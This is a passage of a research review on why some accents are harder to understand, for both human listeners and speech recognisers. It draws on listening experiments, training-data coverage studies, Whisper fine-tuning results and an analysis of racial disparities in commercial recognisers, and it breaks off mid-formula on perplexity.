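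Each recording was a short statement that was obviously true or false, such as "Tomato soup is a liquid" or "Tomato soup is people". Listeners pressed a key to say which it was. Four middle-class men spoke in each accent. Adank and colleagues stretched or compressed the recordings so that each sentence lasted the same time for every speaker. This removed most of the difference in speaking speed, which had the strongest effect when Hung and colleagues tested Google's recogniser on British accents.

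Listeners heard some sentences in quiet and others in steady noise. At 0 decibels (dB) the speech and the noise have equal power, at +3 dB the speech has about twice the power of the noise, and at −3 dB about half. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers from the 20 southern and 21 Glasgow listeners whose results Adank and colleagues kept. Someone who guessed every time would get about 50% wrong.

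| Listeners | Speakers | Quiet | +3 dB | 0 dB | −3 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | Southern | 4 | 13 | 26 | 37 |
| Southern | Glaswegian | 8 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Glasgow | Southern | 4 | 17 | 30 | 36 |
| Glasgow | Glaswegian | 2 | 21 | 31 | 39 |

In moderate noise, the southern listeners' error rate was about 15 percentage points higher on Glaswegian speech than on their own accent, and their correct answers were slower. The Glasgow listeners showed no significant difference between the two accents in errors or speed at any noise level. Since both groups heard the same recordings, the southerners' trouble must have come largely from inexperience with Glaswegian.

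The two accents may still differ in difficulty for listeners with equal experience of both. Adank and colleagues assume that the Glasgow listeners knew both accents equally well, but also say that these listeners had seldom talked with southerners. If they had more practice with Glaswegian, their equal scores would suggest that it is slightly harder. We can also compare how well each group understood its own accent. Across all conditions, southerners got 20% of southern sentences wrong and Glaswegians got 23% of Glaswegian sentences wrong. This three-point difference could easily be chance, because each group had only about 20 listeners and their individual scores varied widely. Yet a real difference of that size would matter, because many accent gaps in speech recognition are only a few points wide. The experiment is good evidence against a large inherent difference between these two accents,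 but it is too small to detect a modest one.

A second experiment added two Latin American men with moderately heavy Spanish accents and used only southern English listeners. Across all conditions, the listeners got 16% of southern sentences wrong, 20% of Glaswegian ones and 32% of Spanish-accented ones. This matches the usual order reported in *Cross accent intelligibility of speech in noise*, in which people understand their own accent best, then other regional accents, then non-native ones. But because the experiment included no listeners who knew Spanish-accented English well, it doesn't show whether the Spanish accent was harder or just less familiar. The difference in mistakes between the two native accents was no longer significant. Adank and colleagues suggest this may be because they kept only two of the four Glaswegian speakers, and those two sounded less different from the southerners.

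### Second-language listeners

For second-language accents, the closest equivalent of the Glasgow listeners is people who have the same accent. Bent and Bradlow (2003) recorded simple English sentences from two Chinese speakers, two Korean speakers and one native speaker of English, then tested how well native and second-language listeners recognised them. Native listeners understood the native speaker best. Second-language listeners understood a fairly proficient speaker who shared their first language about as well as they understood the native speaker. Researchers call this the interlanguage speech intelligibility benefit.

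Five speakers are too few to support a general rule, so *Revisiting the interlanguage speech intelligibility benefit*, by Shu, Wilson and Perkins, used 14 speakers from seven language backgrounds and measured how fast people responded. The 30 Japanese, Chinese and Vietnamese listeners responded significantly faster to English in their own accent. But Fishero and colleagues (2023) list several studies that found little or no benefit. *Intelligibility of natively and nonnatively produced English speech* used recordings of 60 native and non-native speakers in background noise, and reports that the disadvantages of a non-native speaker and a non-native listener added up. If second-language listeners were generally better prepared for accented speech, a non-native speaker should have been less of a disadvantage for them than for native listeners. However, such an average could hide a benefit limited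 to pairs who share a first language.

Even where the benefit is real, it is easy to misread. A Korean listener may find a Korean speaker as clear as an American only because the American is hard to follow. According to *Quantifying the Interlanguage Speech Intelligibility Benefit* (Wang and van Heuven, 2007), native listeners generally understand foreign-accented speech better than anyone else, except possibly listeners who share the speaker's mother tongue. So which speaker is easier depends partly on the listener. To find out how accurately anyone can understand Korean-accented English, researchers would need listeners with both full command of English and long experience of the accent, such as the children of Korean immigrants.

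### How quickly people adapt

If an accent is hard mainly because it is unfamiliar, listeners should improve with practice. Clarke and Garrett (2004) played sentences to American listeners, showed a word on a screen after each one, and asked whether it matched the last word of the sentence. The listeners were slower at first when the speaker had a Spanish accent but, according to Adank and colleagues' summary, they adapted within two to four sentences. *Processing changes when listening to foreign-accented speech* says the improvement takes about a minute of exposure, and that the amount people need varies with the strength of the accent and their previous experience of it.

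People might also get faster because they get used to the task. *Perceptual adjustment to foreign-accented English with short term exposure* (Clarke, 2002) tested for this in an earlier version of the experiment with 16 sentences. One group heard a Spanish accent throughout, while a control group heard it only in the last four. The first group was faster on those four, so some of its improvement came from hearing the accent. However, these experiments measured speed, and a listener can become quicker without understanding many more words.

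Short exposure to an accent doesn't always make it easier to understand. In *The effect of an unfamiliar regional accent on spoken-word comprehension*, Adank and McQueen (2007) asked Dutch listeners to decide whether spoken words referred to living things. The listeners were considerably slower when the speaker had an unfamiliar regional accent, and 20 minutes of listening to the accent made no difference.

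According to *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, people generally get better at understanding a second-language speaker they have heard before, but the improvement carries over to new speakers less consistently. In *Generalized perceptual adaptation to second-language speech*, Americans practised on 60 sentences from one or more second-language speakers. This sometimes helped them understand a speaker with a different first language, but not always, and the benefit was not consistently larger for a speaker they had practised with than for a new one. *Experience and personality modulate pupillary responses during real-time processing* notes that rapid adaptation often levels off below what is predicted for an ideal observer, a hypothetical listener who draws the best possible conclusions from the evidence. How much people improve after a minute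 or an hour of practice is therefore a poor guide to what a recogniser could learn from thousands of hours.

### People and recognisers on the same recordings

*Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, 2024) compared four recognisers with human listeners. Of the four, Whisper did at least as well as the listeners, but its answers often differed from theirs, especially in loud noise, so they did not necessarily have trouble with the same words.

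*Large-scale assessment of speech intelligibility*, by Kim, Goldrick and Bradlow, describes a larger database from the same research group and gives a good idea of how researchers recruit listeners for this kind of comparison. The database contains transcriptions of 139 speakers, 114 of whom had learned English as a second language. Ten native English speakers, recruited online, transcribed each speaker. These listeners had to be adults living in the United States with no history of hearing, speech or language problems, but they did not have to be familiar with the speaker's accent. They heard 15 sentences in loud noise, then 15 at each of six progressively lower noise levels, and finally 15 without noise. Average accuracy ranged from 43.7% to 92.7% for second-language speakers and from 69.9% to 94.8% for native speakers. The clearest second-language speakers were therefore much easier to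 understand than the least clear native speakers.

A recogniser may beat listeners like these, who first heard the speaker only a few minutes earlier, but friends and relatives would probably do better than they did. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) shows how large the difference can be in an extreme case, a Czech speaker whose speech is severely impaired. Eight people who did not know the speaker had an average character error rate of 118%, which is above 100% because they added so many wrong letters. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them reached 42%, which was significantly better than the specially adapted recogniser. This speaker has an impairment rather than an accent, and the assistants have a good idea of what the speaker is likely to say. Still, judging human ability by the eight strangers alone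 would have led to the wrong conclusion that the speech was unintelligible.

The same caution applies to other claims that recognisers have matched people. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) tested five systems on speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. When the speakers read aloud, Whisper averaged a match error rate of 5.4%, which the paper describes as approaching human-level accuracy. (This measure resembles the word error rate but cannot exceed 100%.) *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) found that recognisers did about as well as Dutch native listeners, and sometimes better, on the speech of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. Listeners from Flanders might understand Flemish speech better than listeners from Amsterdam, and so be harder for a recogniser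 to match.

A recogniser can match people overall and still have an accent gap. Chen, Kwong and Creel (2024), in *Accented sentence and word recognition*, gave Whisper and 75 human transcribers 300 sentences from ten speakers with US accents and ten with Mexican Spanish accents. Whisper made more errors on the Spanish-accented speakers. People were better than Whisper at recognising single words cut out of the sentences. Context helped people only when it made the last word easy to predict, as in "The farmer milked the cows". It helped Whisper somewhat even when the last word was hard to predict, as in "The farmer milked the nose", possibly because Whisper needs a longer stretch of sound than people do.

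A comparison of individual sounds also suggests that some machine errors have little to do with how clear the speech is. In *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation*, O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen (2023) compared a recogniser trained mainly on American audiobooks with human annotators. The annotators accepted 95% of Hindi speakers' attempts at the vowel of "boy", but the recogniser got only 57.5% of them right. For Spanish speakers' attempts at the "th" of "thin", the annotators accepted only 39.7%, while the recogniser got 74.1% right. The annotators were judging pronunciation, which is easier when you already know the intended word. Still, the Hindi speakers' vowel was apparently close enough to the expected one for a person, and the recogniser may just have needed more examples of it.

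### Speech units from other languages

Researchers can control the speech a recogniser learns from far more precisely than the speech a person learns from. In *Discrete Tokens Exhibit Interlanguage Speech Intelligibility Benefit*, Onda, Imoto and colleagues (2025) built recognisers that sort English sounds into categories learned from another language, somewhat as a Japanese listener might.

They started with HuBERT, a network trained on untranscribed English speech that turns each short slice of sound into a vector. They ran about 30 hours of native speech in one language through it and grouped the vectors into 2,000 clusters. They could then replace each new slice of sound with the number of its nearest cluster, and these numbers are the speech units. With units learned from Japanese, English "r" and "l" should be more likely to end up in the same cluster, because Japanese does not distinguish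 them.

Finally, Onda and colleagues converted 960 hours of English audiobooks into these units and trained a recogniser on them, once each with the English, Japanese, Chinese and Spanish units. None of the training used foreign-accented English. The table gives the word error rates in percent.

| Speakers | English units | Japanese units | Chinese units | Spanish units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 12.3 | 14.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
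| Japanese | 59.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 57.1 |
| Chinese | 29.8 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| Spanish | 23.4 | 23.3 | 22.4 | 21.8 |
| Arabic | 23.5 | 23.4 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| Hindi | 20.0 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 19.3 |
| Korean | 19.6 | 19.2 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Vietnamese | 35.9 | 36.9 | 34.9 | 35.3 |

Japanese, Chinese and Spanish speakers each got their best result with units from their own language. The improvement over English units was 4.7 percentage points for Japanese speakers, 1.6 for Spanish speakers and 1.2 for Chinese speakers. When one Japanese speaker pronounced the "r" in "appreciated" like an "l", the recogniser wrote "appliciated" with English units but got the word right with Japanese units.

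Recognition of American speakers got worse with every set of foreign units. Japanese units, which helped Japanese speakers, made recognition 2.6 points worse for Americans, slightly worse for Chinese speakers and one point worse for Vietnamese speakers. In a smaller experiment with 100 hours of training speech, Japanese units helped Japanese speakers when there were 500 or 2,000 clusters, but with only 100 clusters they raised the error rate from 91.1% to 94.8%. When Onda and colleagues replaced HuBERT with a version trained on Japanese speech, the error rate rose in every comparison, for Japanese speakers as well as Americans. With that version and 2,000 clusters, Japanese units were no longer better than English ones. This weakens the comparison with human listeners, since Japanese listeners grow up hearing Japanese.

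A shared first language also can't explain the whole pattern, because Chinese and Spanish units beat English ones for all seven second-language groups, including Arabic and Hindi speakers. Onda and colleagues suggest that units work better when the two accents are similar. Another possibility is that foreign units don't capture some fine English distinctions that many learners don't make reliably, whatever their first language.

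The experiment shows that an accent's difficulty for a recogniser depends partly on the speech from which the recogniser learned its categories, even when the transcribed training data stay the same. But changing the categories from English units to Japanese ones narrowed the gap in error rates between Japanese and American speakers, who read from the same set of sentences, only from 47.6 points to 40.3. The remaining 40 points don't measure how hard a Japanese accent is, because these recognisers had still learned English words only from native speakers. Whisper's results indicate that a recogniser can do much better on the last six groups in the table. With far more training, it had a match error rate of about 5% on the collection from which their recordings come.

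## Training experiments: how far data coverage explains the gaps

The most direct way to test whether some accents are harder to recognise even with equal training data would be to record the same number of hours from the same number of speakers in several accents, all reading the same sentences into the same kind of microphone. Researchers would then train a separate recogniser from scratch for each accent and compare the error rates on new speakers of that accent. They could not start from a pretrained model such as Whisper, because developers rarely disclose which accents are in the training data.

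Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with different amounts of speech. If one accent had twice the errors of another after 20 hours of training but the same number after 2,000, it would only need more training speech. If the gap stopped shrinking before it closed, the accent would probably have a higher irreducible error. Several published experiments come close to this design, but they pool the accents in one model, start from a pretrained one, or use unequal amounts of speech.

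### Equal hours for eight English accents

In the 2020 Accented English Speech Recognition Challenge, dozens of teams built recognisers from the same recordings. *The Accented English Speech Recognition Challenge 2020* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a training set with 20 hours of speech from each of eight countries. The speakers read everyday sentences and voice commands into phones in fairly quiet rooms. The paper doesn't report how many speakers each accent had, so the numbers may have been unequal.

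The organisers trained recognisers on all 160 hours together, once with an older design that has a separate acoustic model and once with an end-to-end network. They then repeated the training with another 160 hours of English audiobooks. The table gives the word error rates in percent on speech held back from training.

| Speakers | Older design | Older design + audiobooks | End-to-end | End-to-end + audiobooks |
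|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Japanese | 9.8 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Portuguese | 10.3 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Korean | 11.5 | 11.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| American | 16.0 | 13.1 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| British | 16.9 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| Indian | 17.5 | 18.3 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Chinese | 21.0 | 20.8 | 11.8 | 10.9 |

Equal hours of training speech did not produce equal accuracy. When the end-to-end network learned only from the accented speech, its error rate for Chinese speakers was more than twice its rate for Russian speakers. It also did worse on American and British speakers than on Russian, Japanese, Portuguese and Korean ones. This may be partly because native speakers talk faster and drop more sounds. Chance may also have played a part, since Shi and colleagues considered the held-out speakers too few for statistically reliable results on a related task, identifying accents.

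The audiobooks, which come from a library with many American and British readers, mainly helped American and British speakers. With the older design, the error rate fell by almost three percentage points for these two groups and changed by less than one point for every other group. The end-to-end network improved for everyone, but again most for Americans and Britons. At least some of these accents' usual advantage therefore seems to come from the extra speech that developers have for them.

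Dorn (2019), in *Dialect-Specific Models for Automatic Speech Recognition of African American Vernacular English*, trained separate recognisers for African American English and standard American English. Each outperformed the other on the dialect it was trained on. But the standard recogniser was trained on only six speakers and less than half as many utterances as the African American English one. Error rates ranged from 94% to 119%, which is too high to show which dialect is easier to recognise.

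### A closer test in Irish

The most careful attempt to balance the training speech was for Irish, which has three major dialects and no spoken standard. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) trained a multilingual pretrained model on equal amounts of speech from Ulster, Connacht and Munster, plus five hours from non-native speakers. They then removed one dialect at a time from the training data. They used no separate language model, because the available Irish texts might have favoured one dialect. The test set was balanced across dialects and shared no speakers or sentences with the training set.

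| Training speech | Ulster WER (%) | Connacht WER (%) | Munster WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, 37 hours in total | 39.7 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| No Ulster speech, 38 hours | 52.7 | 36.0 | 33.0 |
| No Connacht speech, 37 hours | 40.5 | 39.1 | 34.7 |
| No Munster speech, 37 hours | 40.5 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| Equal shares, 53.5 hours | 37.4 | 32.5 | 30.7 |
| Equal shares, 143.5 hours | 26.3 | 23.7 | 20.0 |

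Without any Ulster speech in training, the error rate for Ulster speakers was 19.7 percentage points higher than for Munster speakers. With equal shares of training speech and about the same total, the difference was 5.6 points, which suggests that coverage accounted for roughly 70% of the gap. When the training set contained no Munster speech, the gap reversed, and Munster speakers had the highest error rate.

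The remaining gap shrank only slightly with more data, from 6.7 points with 53.5 hours of training speech to 6.3 points with 143.5 hours. In another run, Lonergan and colleagues added 30 hours of Ulster speech to the 16 hours already in the 53.5-hour set. This lowered the Ulster error rate to 31.0%, about the same as the Munster rate with 16 hours of Munster speech. On these figures, it took almost three times as much speech to bring Ulster level with Munster. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the extra speech was mostly broadcast conversation, while the test speakers were reading aloud.

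This still doesn't show that Ulster Irish is inherently harder to recognise. A model trained on all three dialects also learns about each one from the others, and Connacht and Munster are closer to each other than either is to Ulster. Removing a dialect's speech from the training set raised the error rate for its speakers by 4.9 points for Connacht, 12.1 for Munster and 13.0 for Ulster. A dialect with close relatives in the training set therefore has better coverage than its own hours of speech suggest. Training a separate recogniser for each dialect would have removed this advantage, but Lonergan and colleagues did not do this.

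English accents also differ in how much they benefit from training data in other accents. *Leveraging native language information for improved accented speech recognition* (2019) reports on a recogniser trained only on American and Australian speech. It got 15.2% of characters wrong for American speakers, 18.4% for Hispanic speakers and 31.9% for Indian speakers, all recorded in the same conditions. Neither Hispanic nor Indian English was in the training data, but the error rate was only about three points higher for Hispanic speakers than for Americans, and almost 17 points higher for Indian speakers.

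*English Accent Accuracy Analysis in a State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Recognition System* (Cámbara, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a model trained on 44,500 hours of audiobooks. The model did best on speakers from the United States, Canada, Ireland, England and New Zealand, and up to ten percentage points worse on some Asian accents. An accent list for the library that supplied the audiobooks has 48 American and Canadian readers and 26 British ones, but only one or two from countries such as India and the Philippines. Data coverage could therefore explain the gaps, but these figures can't separate the effect of the number of readers with an accent from the effect of that accent's similarity to others.

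### Millions of voice searches

Twenty hours per accent is very little by commercial standards. In *Multi-Dialect Speech Recognition with a Single Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Li, Sainath and colleagues (2017) used about 40,000 hours of Google voice searches in seven dialects of English. They trained one model on the pooled data, then continued training a separate copy on each dialect. They also trained single models that received the speaker's dialect as an extra input. The last column of the table shows the best of these single models.

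| Dialect | Training utterances (millions) | Pooled WER (%) | Separate copies WER (%) | One model with dialect input WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.7 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| India | 8.6 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Britain | 4.8 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| South Africa | 2.4 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Australia | 2.4 | 12.8 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| Nigeria and Ghana | 2.1 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 31.3 |
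| Kenya | 1.4 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 17.4 |

The number of utterances in a dialect is a poor predictor of its error rate. With separate copies, the error rate was 11.0% for South Africa, 12.1% for Australia, and 33.4% for Nigeria and Ghana, although all three groups had similar amounts of speech. Kenya had a third less speech than Nigeria and Ghana but a much lower error rate, while India had nearly twice as much speech as Britain but a higher error rate.

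Accent is only one possible reason. People in different countries search for different things, and a recogniser may have more trouble with a Nigerian surname or street than with the name of an American film star. Phones, background noise, language mixing and transcript quality may also differ. Further training on the Nigerian and Ghanaian searches alone brought no improvement, so interference from the other dialects was probably not the main problem. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found a similar ranking of accents with newer systems. Average error rates were as low as 12–18% on Kenyan and Ugandan English, but above 25% for many systems on West and North African accents. This lasting pattern is a reason to investigate these accents further, but poor data coverage or harder test material could still explain both results.

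The single model that received the dialect as an input had a lower error rate than the separate copies on all seven test sets. Li and colleagues also trained a model to write the transcript and then name the dialect, so it needed no information about the speaker during use. It beat the separate copies on five test sets, tied on the South African one, and was slightly worse on the Indian one, with an error rate of 16.5% against 16.2%.

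The theoretical disadvantage of a single model on short utterances applies to the best possible recognisers. Real recognisers can still improve a lot, and the benefit of training them on seven dialects can outweigh the confusion between dialects. This supports the one-model reading in that a single model can serve several dialects without losing accuracy, but with an error rate above 30% for Nigeria and Ghana, accuracy is not good for every dialect.

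### More speakers or more accents?

If accents can help each other, training on many of them might prepare a recogniser for accents it has never encountered. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*. They separately varied the number of speakers, the amount of speech per speaker and the number of accents. Like Lonergan and colleagues, they started with a multilingual pretrained model, so their results measure the effect of additional transcribed speech.

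For English, Yong and colleagues trained on American audiobook readers and tested on speakers from six second-language groups: Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese. With 300 minutes of training speech from five people, the recogniser got 17.3% of characters wrong. The error rate fell to 15.9% when the same 300 minutes came from ten people, and to 15.7% with 15 people. The extra speakers improved recognition of foreign accents even though all of them were American.

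The same happened in two other languages. For Spanish, the training speakers were Mexican and the test speakers came from Spain. Going from five to 15 training speakers, again with 300 minutes in total, reduced the character error rate from 7.8% to 7.2%. For Mandarin, the training speakers came from one province and the test speakers from seven others. The error rate fell from 60.3% to 39.9% with 150 minutes.

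More speech from a single person did little to improve recognition of the unseen accents. Yong and colleagues increased the training speech from one American reader to up to 40 hours. The recogniser steadily improved on other American speakers, but its character error rate for second-language speakers remained around 20%. The recogniser may have learned that reader's pronunciation more precisely without learning how much pronunciation can vary. Additional hours helped more when they came from many speakers.

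To test the effect of more accents, Yong and colleagues started with training data from 20 Americans, with an hour of speech each, and replaced up to four of them with one Irish, one British, one Canadian and one New Zealand speaker. The error rate on second-language accents fell slightly at first and then rose. Results were similar for Spanish, and the extra accents brought no benefit for Mandarin.

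Adding recordings from ten new regions to a training set also adds new speakers, and these may account for much of the improvement. If the aim is to handle accents that the training set lacks, a developer who can pay for 20 hours of speech might do better with 40 speakers of one accent than with ten speakers who each have a different accent.

However, the experiment included only one speaker for each additional accent, and all the additional English accents were native ones. There is no obvious reason why training on a New Zealander's speech would prepare a recogniser for Vietnamese speakers better than training on another American's. Spanish or Hindi speakers might have helped more, especially since Onda and colleagues found that speech units learned from Chinese and Spanish improved recognition for several unrelated groups of learners.

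Yong and colleagues deliberately kept the test accents out of these training sets, so the result also doesn't mean that speech in the target accent is useless. For comparison, they trained other models on the test accents. They trained the English one on three speakers of each second-language accent and tested it on the fourth. They call these models "toplines" because they regard this as the best possible training data. In Mandarin, models trained on another province's accent performed worse than the topline, and doubling their training hours closed much of the gap. Yong and colleagues therefore recommend more speakers to prepare for accents that a developer can't record. If the developer can record the accent, they advise collecting as much speech as possible from each speaker, while still including many speakers.

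### Adding speech in one accent

Developers usually have a finished recogniser that does badly on a particular accent. They can fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of recordings. Four recent studies did this with versions of Whisper. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues, 2025) used calls to an advice charity in north-east Scotland and a housing association in south-east Scotland. *GC-LoRA* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with speakers of African American English. *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings* (Coats, 2026) used fieldwork interviews recorded in the southern United States between 1968 and 1983. *PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) used new recordings of one Australian, one Indian and one Chinese speaker discussing research papers.

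| Study | Speech added | Hours | WER before (%) | WER after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torgbi and colleagues | North-east Scottish calls | 47 | 33.6 | 24.0 |
| Torgbi and colleagues | South-east Scottish calls | 46 | 22.2 | 17.3 |
| Shankar and colleagues | African American English | 137 | 17.0 | 9.8 |
| Coats | Southern US English | About 275 | 18.5 | 11.8 |
| Jin and colleagues | Australian, Indian and Chinese English | About 3 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

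The last row is the weakest evidence about accents, although its improvement looks the largest for the amount of training data. The same three people discuss the same kind of research in the training and test recordings, so Whisper could have improved by learning their voices and the vocabulary of their field. Coats also divided his recordings by segment instead of by speaker, so the test set includes people whose voices were in the training set. Shankar and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on speakers from a community left out of training.

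Fine-tuning can also teach a recogniser the conventions of the human transcripts it is trained on. Whisper tends to leave out "um" and change non-standard grammar. In one of Coats's examples, a speaker says cotton and corn were all "I growed". Whisper writes "grew", but the fine-tuned model writes "growed", which matches the human transcript. Such corrections matter to linguists, but some have nothing to do with understanding an accent.

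In the Scottish study, accent, subject matter and telephone sound all changed together. Some of the improvement carried over from one region to the other. The model tuned on north-eastern calls got 20.8% of words wrong on south-eastern calls, compared with 22.2% for the original Whisper and 17.3% for the model tuned on south-eastern calls. Both sets are conversations with public-service advisers, so the shared improvement could come from training on talk about benefits and tenancies as well as on Scottish vowels.

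It is hard to tell from these studies how much of the gap remains, because none of them tested a standard accent on matching material. Shankar and colleagues did fine-tune the same version of Whisper on American telephone conversations from across the country. Its error rate there fell from 17.2% to 5.7%, while for African American English it fell from 17.0% to 9.8%. The two error rates started almost equal and ended about four points apart, but the telephone recordings probably include some of the same speakers in training and testing, which would make that test easier.

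In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to find likely examples of African American English among Google's untranscribed voice searches. They had a larger recogniser transcribe these searches, then trained a smaller one on the transcribed audio. The error rate on African American English fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while on mainstream American English it stayed at 5.2%, so the gap shrank from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8.

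Garg and colleagues also compared only two- and three-word phrases that occurred in both groups' searches, to reduce the effect of different vocabulary. On these phrases, the error rate for African American English fell from 2.1% to 1.8% and the rate for other speakers rose from 1.2% to 1.3%, so more than half of the original difference remained. But the training transcripts came from another recogniser and would have contained some of its mistakes. The classifier also chose the test recordings, so they may not represent African American English as a whole.

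The source of the recordings that Garg and colleagues added mattered as well as the number. About 3 million searches from southern states reduced the error rate for African American English to 6.1%, while 5.5 million from large cities reduced it only to 6.3%. The southern set also raised the error rate for mainstream speakers from 5.2% to 5.5%, so part of the narrowing of the gap came from worse recognition of their speech. Adding both sets gave the lowest error rates for both groups.

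### Losses for other speakers

Fine-tuning can make a recogniser worse at speech it previously handled well. After Whisper was fine-tuned on Scottish calls, its error rate on read speech from across the British Isles rose from 3.64% to just under 4%. Torgbi and colleagues attribute part of this rise to harmless differences, such as spelling and the way times are written, but the model also made real mistakes, such as transcribing "Courtney" as "court name".

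The loss was larger in the study by Coats, where the error rate for Southerners reading aloud rose from 5.1% to 6.5%. These speakers come from the same region as the people in the training interviews, so the likely cause is that the training data was old recordings of conversation, while the test used clear modern reading. A developer who checks for losses only in other accents could miss a loss like this.

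A recogniser given very specialised training can be of little use elsewhere. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) reports word error rates of 9.8% and 11.8% for two versions of Whisper tuned on Southeast Asian controllers and pilots. On air traffic recordings from other collections, including speakers with German, Swiss and French accents, the larger version got 41% to 52% of words wrong. The original Whisper did worse on those recordings, so the tuning had helped other speakers a little.

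These losses can be avoided. In the Google experiment with 45 hours of accented recordings, Aksënova and colleagues saw no change on short spoken queries. Garg and colleagues avoided most of the harm to mainstream speakers by making smaller adjustments at each training step. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of voice assistants for banking, found that fine-tuning one recogniser reduced its overall error rate from 18.2% to 16.1%. The gap between the best and worst of four accent groups, which included Scottish and southern English speakers, also narrowed from 2.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

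Training on a mixture of accents does not always improve recognition. Jin and colleagues first tuned Whisper on GLOBE, a large collection with accent labels, and its error rate on their three speakers rose from 13.5% to 15.8%. But Yong and colleagues point out that nearly 95% of GLOBE's training speech is labeled as United States or England. The tuning therefore mostly added more standard accents, and it used read sentences very different from a discussion of research.

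Artificial accents are a cheaper alternative to new recordings, but they have had limited success. In *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues (2023) converted American audiobooks into speech with other accents and added 53 hours per accent to the training data. For a recogniser trained from scratch, the error rate on the added accent fell by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points, for example from 23.5% to 22.0% for Hindi speakers. This recogniser did not improve on European accents missing from the training set. A second recogniser, pretrained on American speech, got worse for Arabic and Mandarin speakers when trained on artificial speech in their accents.

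### How much speech a developer would need

Some tens of hours of speech in the right accent and setting are enough to clearly improve a pretrained recogniser. The 46 and 47 hours of Scottish calls removed 22% and 29% of the errors, and 137 hours of African American English removed 42%. These percentages are probably higher than the effect of accent alone, because they include whatever the models learned about topics, recording conditions and transcription style. Many errors also remain, and a call transcript with 24% of its words wrong is far from accurate by most definitions.

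Each additional hour of training speech tends to help less than the one before. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) found that Whisper improved most steeply over the first 50 hours. After that, progress was uneven, and the error rate for Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, was still above 30% after 100 hours. An English accent should need less speech than a new language, because the recogniser has already been trained on English words and spelling. But the Google searches from Nigeria and Ghana, which amounted to about 2,400 hours if they were of average length, show that even a large collection may not be enough.

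There is less evidence on how many speakers are needed. In the English experiment by Yong and colleagues, going from five to ten speakers lowered the error rate by 1.4 points, and going from ten to 15 lowered it by only 0.2. This does not show that 15 speakers are enough, because the recogniser was trained on five hours of speech in total, all from American speakers, and adding speakers might help more with a larger training set. The number needed is probably much higher for second-language accents than for regional native ones, because learners vary more.

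The larger fine-tuning collections come from well over a hundred people. Coats had 139 speakers. Shankar and colleagues trained on most of a collection that *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) describes as more than 150 interviews in several American cities. Neither study repeated the training with fewer speakers, so it is unclear whether fewer would have been enough for the reported improvement. Researchers at Howard University, working with Google, have since collected 600 hours of African American English from speakers in 32 states, more than four times the amount Shankar and colleagues used for training.

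## Error analyses: where in the recogniser accents fail

Training a recogniser on more speech in an accent usually reduces its errors on that accent, but the improvement doesn't show which part of the system was making them. The errors may come from the acoustic model, the language model or, in newer designs, a decoder that produces words with no basis in the recording. The source matters because more recordings of the accent are an obvious remedy for confused vowels but perhaps not for invented words.

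### Black and white speakers on five commercial systems

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, made the best-known attempt to find out. They tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The interviews with Black speakers, who used African American English to varying degrees, took place in Washington, D.C.; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The white speakers were from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. The researchers cut the interviews into excerpts of 5 to 50 seconds and matched the two groups by age, gender and excerpt length, which left 2,141 excerpts per group.

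Across the five systems, the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. The rate was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The error rate was above 50%, which makes a transcript nearly useless, in 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers but only 1.6% of those from white speakers.

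Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap, starting with vocabulary. They listed every word each system had produced at least once and checked how many of the speakers' words were on its list. Google's list contained 98.7% of the words Black speakers said and 98.6% of those white speakers said, so missing words could not explain the gap.

The systems' language models might also have been worse at predicting what the Black speakers would say. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For an excerpt with the words x₁ to x_N,

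perplexity = exp(−[1 ÷ (N − 1)] × the sum from i = 2 to N of log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

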